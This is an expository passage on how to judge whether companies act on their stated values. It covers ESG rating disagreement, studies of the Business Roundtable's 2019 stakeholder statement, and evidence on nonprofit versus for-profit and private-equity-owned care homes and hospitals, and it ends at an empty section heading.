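Employee reviews can pick up bullying that an inspector would miss, but they record impressions. After a year of the wellness programme, employees who had been offered it were more likely to say that management prioritised health and safety, although Jones and colleagues found no improvement in their health.

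Regulators' records depend on which events must be reported by law and which sites inspectors visit. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reportable accidents are those that kill at least one person or put at least three in hospital, so an explosion that killed no one and hospitalised two workers wouldn't appear. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note that joining a self-regulation scheme may lead to fewer inspections. If so, members could have fewer recorded violations just because inspectors visit them less often.

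Court findings come after both sides have had a chance to challenge the evidence, but they come late and can conflict, as juries' verdicts on Johnson & Johnson's talc did. Direct measurement is usually the best evidence of physical harm, provided the organisation can't tell when it is happening. Volkswagen's software, for example, could detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test.

When a company's injury figures, inspection record and employees' accounts all support the same conclusion, that conclusion is stronger than any one source could make it, because for it to be wrong, different people would have had to make mistakes in the same direction.

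### How far ratings disagree

Specialist agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance and sell the scores to investors. These ratings turn all this work into a single number, but the agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between different agencies' credit ratings, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, is 0.99.

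To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts.

- Scope is what an agency chooses to include. One might count lobbying while another ignores it. Scope accounted for 38% of the disagreement.
- Measurement is how an agency assesses something. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour-related court cases. This accounted for 56%.
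- Weight is how much each category counts towards the total. It accounted for only 6%.

Under an alternative method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. Investors therefore can't resolve most of the disagreement by deciding how much they care about, say, pollution compared with pay. Agencies differed even on simple facts. Their scores for whether a company had separated the jobs of chairperson and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

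Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, possibly because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so their general impression of a company affects every score. A good score for human rights may therefore partly reflect an analyst's good opinion of the company's environmental policy.

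Agencies can also disagree because they compare a company with different peers. For example, one agency classifies British American Tobacco as a food and beverage company, while another compares it with other tobacco companies (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026, *Peer Groups Matter*). In the paper's simulation of two agencies' scores, differences in industry classification and peer groups accounted for about 30% of the disagreement at industry level.

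*ESG Rating Disagreement and the Size of the Investable Universe* (2026) shows that the problem has lasted, using six agencies' scores for listed American companies from 2003 to 2022. Correlations between the agencies' scores stayed low throughout, and at least half of the companies received both favourable and unfavourable ratings in the same year. Barely 10% of companies were above the median for all six agencies, compared with about half if the agencies had agreed perfectly and fewer than 2% if they had assigned scores at random. The ratings therefore contain some shared information, but a company with a poor record can often find a favourable one.

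Changes in a rating can be misleading too. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* reports evidence that review committees at MSCI, the largest ESG rating provider, often adjusted scores to stop companies from crossing the threshold for an upgrade or downgrade. Other raters change what they measure. JUST Capital, an American nonprofit that ranks companies, cut its dataset from 236 data points in 2024 to 85 in 2025, according to the consultancy ERM (2025). Such a change could move a company's ranking even if its conduct stayed the same. Some agencies also revise scores they have already published, as *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) notes, so anyone who relies on a rating should save a dated copy.

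Investors, not the rated companies, pay for ESG ratings, so companies can't choose a lenient agency the way the plants in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor. Conflicts of interest can still arise. According to HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, one agency gave higher ratings to companies that shared an owner with it.

*The Market for ESG Ratings* argues that regulators shouldn't treat less disagreement among rating agencies as a goal in itself. If every agency copied the same company reports, they would agree perfectly but could all be wrong. Someone who wants to know about drivers' working hours would do better to look for the underlying data on hours than to rely on the overall score.

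### How measures fail

A disclosure score is a rating based on what an organisation publishes about itself. Kim and colleagues found that one agency scored some topics on performance alone, while another averaged performance with a score for disclosing figures or having public documentation. Under the second method, a company can raise its score by publishing a policy without changing its behaviour. Missing information can also lower a score, which penalises small organisations that can't afford a reporting department. Ratings of AI developers that draw on published safety policies can have the same weakness.

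Disclosure still has value, since outsiders can't check what an organisation keeps secret, but it is a mistake to treat it as good performance. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) measures the two separately. It compares each company's climate disclosure score with its emissions relative to its size, and uses the gap between them as a measure of greenwashing.

Once a score brings rewards, organisations have a reason to improve the score instead of the thing it measures. Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on a rating might "hit the target" but "miss the point". A higher score can also attract investment when the company has done nothing differently. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) cites research by Choi and colleagues, who found that ESG funds were more likely to buy a company's shares after a purely mechanical upgrade.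 Gaming is sometimes visible in the data. In Gujarat, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

A group of organisations can look better on average because its worst members have dropped out of the data. Suppose five companies of equal size have signed up to a scheme, and they have 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 violations per 1,000 staff, an average of 10. If the two worst companies leave, the average falls to 8, although no company has improved. A study should therefore follow every company that signed at the start, including those that quit or went bankrupt. Restricting a study to organisations with complete data can have a similar effect. When Berg and colleagues kept only the companies that all six agencies had rated, average scores rose for every agency.

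Whole studies can also go unpublished. Jones and colleagues estimated that wellness studies without a statistically significant result were only a third as likely to be published as those that found significant reductions in spending or absence. Averaging the published results would therefore overstate the benefits of wellness programmes.

Organisations that look hard for problems can seem worse than those that don't. Suppose a company has 20 violations per 1,000 staff and detects half of them, so it reports 10. It then cuts violations to 15 and opens a confidential hotline that helps it detect 80%, so it reports 12. Actual violations have fallen by a quarter, but reported violations have risen by a fifth. In Gujarat, independently paid auditors reported higher pollution, relative to the rechecks, than ordinary auditors did, even though the plants they audited had become cleaner. Someone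 with only the audit reports could have concluded that the reform had failed.

Looking at outcomes that are difficult to hide can help guard against this. If reported minor injuries rise while deaths and hospital admissions fall, better reporting is a more likely explanation than worse safety. Deaths are rare, though, so a single company may need many years of data to distinguish a pattern from chance. A faster check is for outsiders to make unannounced inspections of a random sample of sites at every company, using the same method each time.

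## What studies find about companies that proclaim values

Employees are well placed to notice whether a company's stated values guide what it does. In a study published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull therefore compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers.

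### What employees say

The researchers first measured how much each company emphasised a value, giving the value less weight if it appeared in a longer list. Charles Schwab named innovation as one of four core values, so it got a weight of 25%. Quicken Loans named it as one of 19, so it got 5%. A company that didn't mention it got zero. The researchers then grouped the companies into 33 industries and ranked each company only against others in the same industry.

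They also scored how employees talked about nine common values. If half the employees who discussed integrity at a company did so positively, the company scored 50% for integrity. If stated values shaped behaviour, companies that stressed integrity should have scored better on it than others in their industry.

The correlations between emphasis and employees' views were very weak for all nine values, and negative for four (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity). Correlations this weak can fall below zero by chance, so the negative ones don't show that stressing a value such as diversity makes a company worse at it.

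Employee reviews are better evidence of whether colleagues cooperate than of how a company treats outsiders. A Volkswagen assembly worker who didn't know about the emissions software could have sincerely praised the company's integrity.

Employees may also judge a company by what it promised them. A company that advertises respect might treat people slightly better than its rivals do, but also attract recruits who care a lot about respect and complain about lapses that others would ignore. Its score could then match its rivals', and the study would miss the benefit.

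The lists of values and the reviews may also be too noisy for any study to find a link between them. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) looked into this with different data in *The Value of Corporate Values*. They collected the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, advertised on their websites, and compared them with staff surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute. The institute questions a sample of each company's employees instead of relying on volunteers.

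They found no correlation either, but both sources contained some real information. Companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, and the survey answers correlated with several measures of company performance. Managers' answers matched the websites no better than other employees' did, so the mismatch wasn't simply a failure to pass the values on to junior staff. Guiso and colleagues suspected that some companies advertise safety to cover up a poor record, and gave BP as an example. The correlation between advertising safety and employees' sense of physical safety was negative, but too weak to distinguish from zero.

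The MIT Sloan Management Review article advises companies to spell out the behaviour they expect, citing the concrete guidelines that Amazon and Nvidia, two of the highest-ranked companies for innovation, give their staff. The advice is sensible, but the two examples are weak evidence for it unless we know how many low-ranked companies have guidelines too.

### Trusted managers and commercial success

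*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), the published version of the S&P 500 research, concluded that proclaimed values appear irrelevant to a company's performance. But companies did better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

Guiso and colleagues had a theory about why trust in managers might matter. If a company wants to be known for excellent customer care, its staff will be tempted to cut corners, and no contract can stop them, because nobody can prove in court that service was slightly worse than it should have been. Colleagues can see it and shun the person responsible, but they will do so only if most of them share the norm and senior managers follow it too. On this theory, publishing the value achieves little if senior managers don't keep their word.

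The working paper, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), found that companies scoring one standard deviation higher for managers' integrity tended to be 0.09 standard deviations more profitable. Their Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, tended to be 0.19 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If both measures follow a bell curve, these modest differences are like moving from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile for profitability and the 58th for Tobin's Q.

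These are commercial results, and they don't show whether a company does good. A cigarette maker whose managers always keep their word to staff could be highly profitable and still harm its customers. The working paper also counts a lower share of unionised workers as a sign of better industrial relations. Workers may have felt no need for a union, but they may also have had less power to form one.

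Even the link with commercial performance may not be causal. The data compare companies with one another and don't follow them as their cultures change. Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture* that we therefore can't tell whether a strong culture improves performance or good performance strengthens the culture. Staff at a thriving company may get better pay, think well of their employer and rate it highly on everything, including honesty.

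Guiso and colleagues tried to remove this "halo effect" by adjusting for answers to statements that should have little to do with integrity, such as "I can be myself around here", and the link between integrity and performance remained. But in the 2011 draft they had found that employees' answers to all the questions were so closely correlated that the survey in effect measured a single thing, so the later results may reflect general contentment rather than managers' integrity in particular. Companies also had to apply to take part, so the survey leaves out companies with little interest in what their staff think.

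### Values that staff act on

Graham, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Corporate Culture*, surveyed nearly 1,900 chief executives and finance chiefs at 1,348 North American companies. They distinguished a company's values, the ideals employees are meant to pursue, from its norms, the everyday practices that reflect those values. For example, integrity is a value, and being willing to report unethical conduct is a norm.

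Of the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed, 52% said that their company's culture followed its stated values very closely, but only 16% said that the culture was exactly where it should be. The researchers didn't find a strong relation between how closely a company followed its stated values and its business results. Norms mattered at least as much as values, and formal policies such as pay could reinforce or undermine both.

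One illustration uses two imaginary banks that both list integrity as a value. At one, managers tick boxes and aim to avoid being indicted. At the other, employees are expected to keep their word and to speak up when colleagues don't. The banks may behave identically in routine cases and differ only when something happens that the rules don't cover. Wells Fargo's sales targets are an example of a formal policy that undermined a stated value.

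One weakness of the survey is that the same executives described their company's culture and its results, so someone proud of the company might have rated both highly. Graham and colleagues could check the answers of executives who identified themselves against public accounts. Companies with stronger norms were indeed more profitable, though this was again a commercial result.

Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) measured whether employees believe in their company's purpose, using four statements from the Great Place to Work surveys, including "I'm proud to tell others I work here". A sense of purpose alone didn't predict later financial performance, but it was associated with better performance at companies where employees also said that management gave clear direction. A company's stated purpose may therefore matter when its staff believe in it and know what it requires of them, but an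 outsider can't learn either from its website.

### The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement

Profits and staff surveys don't measure how a company treats most of the people it might harm. Two studies of the same pledge come closer, but they reach opposite conclusions.

The Business Roundtable is a group of chief executives of large American companies. From 1997 it held that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement promising to "deliver value" to all stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities.

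Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, asked whether the signatories already treated stakeholders better than other companies, and whether they improved after signing. They compared the 141 listed signatories with usable data to 3,961 other listed companies, weighted so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in size, profitability, growth, debt and several other respects. Their main outcome was whether federal agencies had penalised a company for breaking the law, according to a database kept by the nonprofit Good Jobs First.

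Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have committed at least one violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Signatories' own operations and the energy they bought also produced more carbon emissions per dollar of revenue. Signatories didn't improve relative to their peers on violations or emissions per dollar between 2018 and 2020, or between 2017–18 and 2020–21.

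Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, defend the statement as a costly signal of the kind Spence described. They argue that a chief executive who signs and then treats employees badly risks being called a hypocrite as well as a bad employer. The signature may also attract investors who will oppose such treatment. Both consequences should be worse for someone who doesn't mean to keep the promise. They accept that some signatories may have lied, and claim only that a signature is useful, if "fuzzy", information.

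They tested this with scores from Refinitiv, an ESG rating provider. In 2019 signatories scored higher than other listed companies of similar size and finances on employees, communities, human rights, emissions, resource use and environmental innovation, but not clearly higher on product responsibility. Signatories still scored higher in the same six areas in 2021.

Because the statement mentions human dignity, Dammann and Lawrence also looked at which companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In their main estimates, signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to have withdrawn than non-signatories.

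### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies cover much the same signatories, so their findings conflict mostly because they measured different things. The difference is clearest for emissions. Signatories had their largest lead on the emissions score, one of seven Refinitiv scores for 2019, yet Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that they emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue than their peers.

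Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories had higher overall Refinitiv scores, but they think such ratings mislead. They cite their own earlier research, in which ESG scores were correlated with how much a company disclosed but not with its emissions or its record of obeying the law. If that is right, a selection effect could explain the signatories' high scores, because companies that publish many policies and reports may also be more likely to sign a public statement.

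Dammann and Lawrence reply that the dispute over ratings doesn't matter for their purposes, because a signature that predicts a company's future ratings is useful to investors who care about those ratings. This is a fair defence when an investor's fund must hold highly rated companies, but predicting ratings doesn't help an employee who wants to know whether a warehouse is safe, since a company can have a good workforce score and still break safety law.

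The findings on ratings after 2019 also seem to conflict. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the signatories' lead in overall Refinitiv scores shrank, while Dammann and Lawrence found that signing predicted faster improvement in scores for employees and communities. Both can be true, because Dammann and Lawrence looked at individual categories and compared companies that had started with similar scores. A company that scores 80 out of 100 has less room to improve than one that scores 40, so low scorers can catch up and shrink the signatories' average lead even if signatories improve more than other companies that started with the same score.

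The improvement on communities held up in all of Dammann and Lawrence's further checks. The improvement on employees was statistically significant in only two of them, and the researchers advise caution about it. They found no evidence that signing predicted better environmental scores.

### How good is each measure?

Federal penalties are a useful measure because the companies don't control the data and because the statement specifically promises to treat employees fairly and protect the environment. But a company with more sites has more chances to be penalised. Suppose every site has a 1% chance of a penalty each year. A company with 50 sites would then have about a 39% chance of at least one penalty (1 − 0.99^50), and a company with 100 sites about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100). The larger company would look 24 percentage points worse even though its sites were just as well run.

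Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched companies on market value, which is only loosely related to how many sites a company has. They got similar results when they used total assets or the number of employees instead, so size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It could still explain part of it if signatories run more factories or shops than other companies with as many employees.

Most of the violations led to small fines. The median penalty for breaking workplace safety rules is less than $10,000. For some more serious matters, such as large settlements over pay or discrimination and sanctions for financial misconduct, the study found no significant difference between signatories and their peers. The 21.2-point gap could therefore mostly reflect minor lapses, although a small fine doesn't always mean a small harm. Raghunandan and Rajgopal point out that the federal workplace safety agency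 can't increase a fine because a worker died.

Finding no improvement also doesn't show that signing had no effect. The study covers at most two full years after the statement, and the pandemic disrupted both. A company that started to redesign its factories in 2019 might not have finished by 2021. Raghunandan and Rajgopal accept that signatories could still improve later.

Leaving Russia is a better test than a rating in one respect, because a company can't do it just by publishing a policy and may have to give up revenue. But the estimate depends heavily on which companies are compared. The main sample had more than 4,000 companies, most of which presumably had no business in Russia to end. Dammann and Lawrence also ran a separate comparison of the roughly 250 American companies on the Yale School of Management's list of how businesses responded to the invasion. Among these, signatories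 were 8 to 9 points more likely to withdraw.

The result is weaker if companies that suspended or scaled back their Russian business are counted along with those that left. The difference among companies on the Yale list is then about 4 points and no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. So signatories may have been more likely to leave Russia entirely, but there is less evidence that they were more likely to cut back at all.

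It is also unclear how much we can learn about the promise from companies leaving Russia. The statement doesn't mention Russia, and nobody could have chosen withdrawal as a test in 2019. Companies also had commercial reasons to leave, such as sanctions and threatened customer boycotts. Household names, which include many signatories, may have felt more of that pressure. Knowing that a company left is also not enough to conclude that it helped Ukrainians. We would need to know what happened to the business afterwards, since a local buyer might have kept it running and paid the same taxes.

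A company's violations are therefore the best evidence here of how it treats its workers and neighbours, and its ratings are the weakest. If Raghunandan and Rajgopal's comparison is sound, a signature is evidence against a company obeying labour and environmental law. It may be weak evidence that the company will take a public stand when much of the world is watching.

### Was signing costly?

The costly-signal argument also depends on how much an insincere chief executive stood to lose. Newspapers criticised signatories that laid off or furloughed workers during the pandemic. But the statement sets no thresholds or deadlines, so a chief executive can nearly always argue that a layoff served stakeholders in the long run. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before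 signing. This suggests they did not expect the statement to change how their companies were run.

Share prices provide little further evidence. Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories' shares rose by about 0.5% relative to other companies' when the statement came out, but the rise was not statistically significant once they accounted for share prices moving together. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no reaction in the first few days.

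Another test compares the original signatories with companies that joined later. The original 181 couldn't know how investors would react, while the 59 that had joined by November 2022 could see that signing was safe. If risk keeps insincere companies away, the original signatories should have the better records. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the original signatories had worse records than their peers, while the late signers' records were no different from those of their peers. This is only weak evidence against the costly-signal argument, because just 40 of the late signers had usable data.

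### Could professing good values make conduct worse?

Some psychologists think that people who have just done or said something virtuous feel freer to behave badly, an effect they call moral licensing. If this also applies to organisations, a company's value statement could make its behaviour worse.

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested the idea in a field experiment. They hired people online for a short transcription job and told some of them that the employer would also give money to charity. More of these workers shirked or cheated than the others. The experiment is useful because the workers believed they were doing an ordinary job, and the economists chose at random whom to tell about the donation. But it shows temporary workers cheating their employer, which is quite different from a company mistreating its employees or polluting a river.

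The wider evidence for moral licensing is shaky. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found a modest average effect. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed such data to allow for unpublished studies, and found a smaller effect with one method and none with another. Some attempts to repeat well-known licensing experiments have also failed.

Moral licensing doesn't explain the Business Roundtable results well either. The signatories already had worse violation records than their peers in 2018, before the statement existed. If signing had led them to behave worse, that gap should have widened after 2019, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant change.

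More likely, companies with worse records were more willing to sign, much as companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that signatories may have wanted to distract regulators and the public from those records. They can't test this motive directly, but they note that signatories spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying as their peers. The difference is much smaller among companies with recorded lobbying, and a company may lobby for many reasons.

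Raghunandan and Rajgopal also tested a kinder explanation, that new chief executives signed to make up for what their predecessors had done. They found no difference between the records of signatories that had changed chief executive between 2014 and 2018 and the records of those that hadn't.

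## What nonprofit status and a change of owner do to results

A nonprofit may make a profit but may not pay it out to the people who control it. This rule, the non-distribution constraint, changes what those people stand to gain from treating others badly. It might therefore improve behaviour where a statement of values fails to, such as the Business Roundtable's, which didn't stop the chief executives who signed it from doing anything.

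### Why customers might trust a nonprofit

The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that when buyers can't judge or enforce the quality of a service, a nonprofit has less reason to cut corners, because the people who run it can't pocket the savings. For example, a woman who pays for her father's care home can't see how often the night staff check on him, and would struggle to prove in court that they didn't check often enough. A for-profit owner can therefore save money by cutting staff after she has paid. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) describes Hansmann's argument as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

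Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this argument into a simple model. Suppose the founder of a care home could save $100,000 a year by removing a night nurse, but would lose something she values at $60,000, such as her good name or peace of mind. If the home is for-profit, she keeps the savings and comes out $40,000 ahead, so she removes the nurse. If it is a nonprofit, she can only spend the savings inside the organisation, for example on perks like a better office or longer holidays. If each dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to her, she gains $50,000 and loses $60,000, so she keeps the nurse.

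In general, the founder cuts quality if

d × savings > non-financial cost

where d is what a dollar of savings is worth to her. It equals 1 in a for-profit and is below 1 in a nonprofit.

The argument can fail if the numbers change. A founder with no conscience and no reputation to lose has no non-financial reason to keep the nurse, so she removes the nurse under either legal form. A founder who can award herself perks worth 80 cents on the dollar gains $80,000 by removing the nurse, so she does it too. If she can later convert the home into a for-profit and take the money, d goes back to 1. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible, because it restricts what a converted organisation can do with its past profits, although they acknowledged some abuses.

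The argument also matters less where something else protects buyers. Diamond sellers don't need to be nonprofits because the nonprofit Gemological Institute of America can certify their stones. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extended the model to repeated dealings and found that founders prefer for-profit status when they can sustain a reputation for quality. Nonprofit status should therefore help most where customers buy once, can't judge what they got and can't easily leave, as in many care homes.

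*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what the two kinds of manager would gain from cheating. The example suggests one reason to doubt that comparison, since the founder's choice depends on her own gains and losses. A nonprofit manager who would gain $50,000 of perks by removing the nurse, and lose only $40,000 from a damaged reputation, would still remove the nurse. That a for-profit owner would gain $100,000 does not change her decision.

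In the model, founders who care more about quality also usually have more reason to choose nonprofit status. Nonprofit care homes could therefore be better because of the people who founded them. If so, forcing a for-profit owner to become nonprofit would improve quality less than a comparison of the two groups suggests.

### Deaths in Australian care homes

*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 2013 to 2018 on 205,079 people aged 65 or over who entered 2,226 Australian care homes for the first time. The researchers matched residents of for-profit homes with similar residents of nonprofit homes in the same kind of area, and followed them for a year.

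In metropolitan areas, residents of for-profit homes died at a rate 13% higher than residents of nonprofit homes (hazard ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.18). In inner regional areas, which lie outside the big cities but have reasonable access to services, the rate was 17% higher (1.17, 1.09 to 1.26). In more remote areas the ratio was 0.99, but only 7% of residents lived there and the interval was wide (0.84 to 1.17), so a gap as large as the one in the cities could easily have gone undetected.

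These percentages are relative differences in death rates, not percentage points. If 20 of every 100 residents of nonprofit homes died within a year, a hazard ratio of 1.13 would mean about 22 deaths per 100 in for-profit homes. That is a serious difference across a country, but a family choosing between two particular homes would learn more from visiting them.

The matched characteristics included age, sex, dementia, other illnesses, medicines, earlier hospital visits and how disadvantaged the resident's area was. The researchers also excluded people who needed palliative care on arrival. But residents weren't randomly assigned to homes. Residents whose children visit daily may be more likely both to get into a popular nonprofit home and to survive the year, and none of the matched characteristics directly measures family visits.

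The study didn't adjust for staffing, but this isn't necessarily a flaw. If for-profit homes have more deaths because they employ fewer nurses, adjusting for staffing would hide part of the effect we want to measure.

For-profit and nonprofit homes showed no clear difference in emergency department visits or unplanned hospital stays. Hospital visits alone are hard to interpret, though, because a home can have few either because its staff prevent falls and infections or because they are slow to send sick residents to hospital. Residents of government homes in inner regional areas had a 32% lower risk of an emergency visit than residents of nonprofit homes, but a 20% higher death rate.

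The government homes are also a problem for the theory. Their managers can't keep profits either, so if the non-distribution constraint fully explained the results, these homes should have looked more like the nonprofits. Residents of the government homes may have been frailer in ways not shown in the records, or nonprofits may have another advantage, such as the motives of the people who run them.

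### Older evidence on care homes

Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016), in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, reviewed earlier research and argued that it was strong enough to guide policy. They drew on a meta-analysis of 82 studies. In 40 studies, every statistically significant measure of quality favoured nonprofit nursing homes, while in 3 every one favoured for-profit homes. The rest found mixed results or no significant difference.

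Nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and 9% fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying in one position for too long. They also did better on physical restraints and inspection failures, but those differences could have been due to chance. The meta-analysis estimated that American nursing home residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all the homes. This is a modest improvement, since the United States has well over a million nursing home residents.

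Two of the studies that Ronald and colleagues reviewed dealt with selection better than most. They covered almost 14,000 American homes and used the distance from each person's address to the nearest nonprofit and for-profit homes as an instrumental variable. People tend to choose a home nearby, and living close to a for-profit home shouldn't in itself make anyone sicker. Both studies found more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes, and one also found worse mobility, pain and everyday functioning. The Australian study found no difference in hospital admissions, perhaps because the two countries pay for and regulate care differently.

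Studies of homes that changed status can help separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the kind of home that adopts it. Some quality measures fell after homes in the United States and Sweden became for-profit, as the theory predicts. But homes that switched from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved before the switch as well as after it. The switch can't have caused the earlier improvement, so better management or some other change probably explains at least part of the pattern.

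Comparing homes in the same area may also hide some of the benefit of nonprofits. Ronald and colleagues report that where nonprofit or public homes dominate, for-profit homes tend to provide better care, possibly because they have to compete with a higher standard. In areas dominated by for-profit homes, some nonprofits start to pursue revenue at the expense of quality.

### When private equity buys a nursing home

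For-profit owners also differ from one another. Private equity firms buy companies mainly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay, and usually aim to sell within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of the profits. Private equity owners have more to gain from raising profits quickly than someone who plans to run a nursing home for decades.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American nursing homes after such purchases. They identified 128 deals involving 1,674 homes and used records of 4.2 million patients on short stays under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Most of these patients were recovering after hospital treatment. About one in six of the 4.2 million died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

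The researchers first compared the change at each home after its purchase with changes at other for-profit homes in the same market. By this measure, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average. But the purchased homes had also started to admit healthier patients, including fewer with dementia, so the death rate should have fallen if care had stayed the same.

To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used distance as the earlier studies had. For each patient, they measured how much further away the nearest private-equity home was than the nearest other home. Patients who lived relatively close to a private-equity home were much more likely to go to one, but were otherwise similar in age, sex and health. Using this method, they estimated that going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average.

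The 11% applies most directly to patients who pick a nursing home because it is close. A further analysis suggested a similar average effect across Medicare patients, although some patients seemed to benefit slightly. The estimate assumes that distance affects survival only through the choice of home, which nobody can fully test.

The changes in staffing make the result more plausible. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle more of the medical tasks. Deaths rose by about 14% of the average among patients with fewer illnesses and by about 8% among those with more. This pattern fits a loss of everyday attention better than a loss of medical skill.

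Some of the money went to lenders and landlords instead of care. Interest payments more than tripled after the purchases, and rent rose because owners often sold the buildings and leased them back. In one of the largest deals, the private equity firm Carlyle bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to pay rent on homes it had previously owned, and it entered bankruptcy in 2018.

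Gupta and colleagues also cite less alarming research. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of worse care, although it didn't examine deaths. In two other studies, homes owned by private equity firms did at least as well as others during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gupta and colleagues caution that private equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the effect might be different in the homes the firms didn't buy.

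Gupta and colleagues left out nonprofit homes, so their study doesn't measure what happens when a home loses its nonprofit status. The 11% is the estimated effect of one kind of for-profit owner compared with others. It supports the theory's idea that stronger incentives to make money can hurt patients who can't judge their care. But it doesn't show that the risk of death would rise by 11% if a local charity sold its care home to a long-established company.

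### Hospitals with different owners

Hospital care is also hard for patients to judge, and American hospitals may be nonprofit, for-profit or public. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit with 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states, using more than 1.17 million Medicare admissions in 2024. It adjusted for differences that included the patients' illnesses and the hospitals' size, teaching role and location.

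The death rate within 30 days of admission was 0.48 percentage points higher at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones for surgical patients, and 1.13 points higher for medical patients. In the nonprofit group, 8.8% of all patients died within 30 days.

McHugh and colleagues also surveyed nurses, and 71% of those at for-profit hospitals said that staffing wasn't safe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Differences in staffing accounted for 45% of the gap in surgical deaths and 40% of the gap in medical deaths. Hansmann's argument predicts this sort of saving on staff, because few patients know how many other people their nurse is looking after. For-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9%, against a loss of 1.8% at nonprofits, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the difference in staffing.

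The study took its death counts from insurance records, but its staffing figures are nurses' opinions. The sample included only 1,226 nurses from the for-profit hospitals, fewer than nine per hospital on average. Nurses who dislike their employer for other reasons may also be more likely to call their workload unsafe. Because the study covered a single year, it can't show whether any hospital got worse when its ownership changed.

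*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Leung, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.6 million admissions for heart attacks between 2013 and 2022. After adjustment for differences between patients, those treated at for-profit hospitals had 15% higher odds of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Over the decade, the share of patients who returned fell from 11.5% to 10.5% at other hospitals but hardly changed at for-profit hospitals.

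Among patients who returned to the same hospital, those at for-profits had more breathing and kidney complications but fewer heart complications than those at other hospitals, and were about as likely to die there. Before any adjustment, 6.26% of patients at for-profit hospitals and 6.53% at other hospitals died during the first stay. For-profits spent about $4,300 less on the first stay, which could mean they were more efficient or provided less care.

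The two studies contradict each other less than it may seem. Leung and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, whereas McHugh and colleagues also counted people who died at home within 30 days. Leung and colleagues also grouped government hospitals with nonprofits, so their results don't isolate the effect of nonprofit status. Even so, anyone who says that for-profit hospitals are worse should specify for which patients and by which measure.

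### Hospitals that became for-profit

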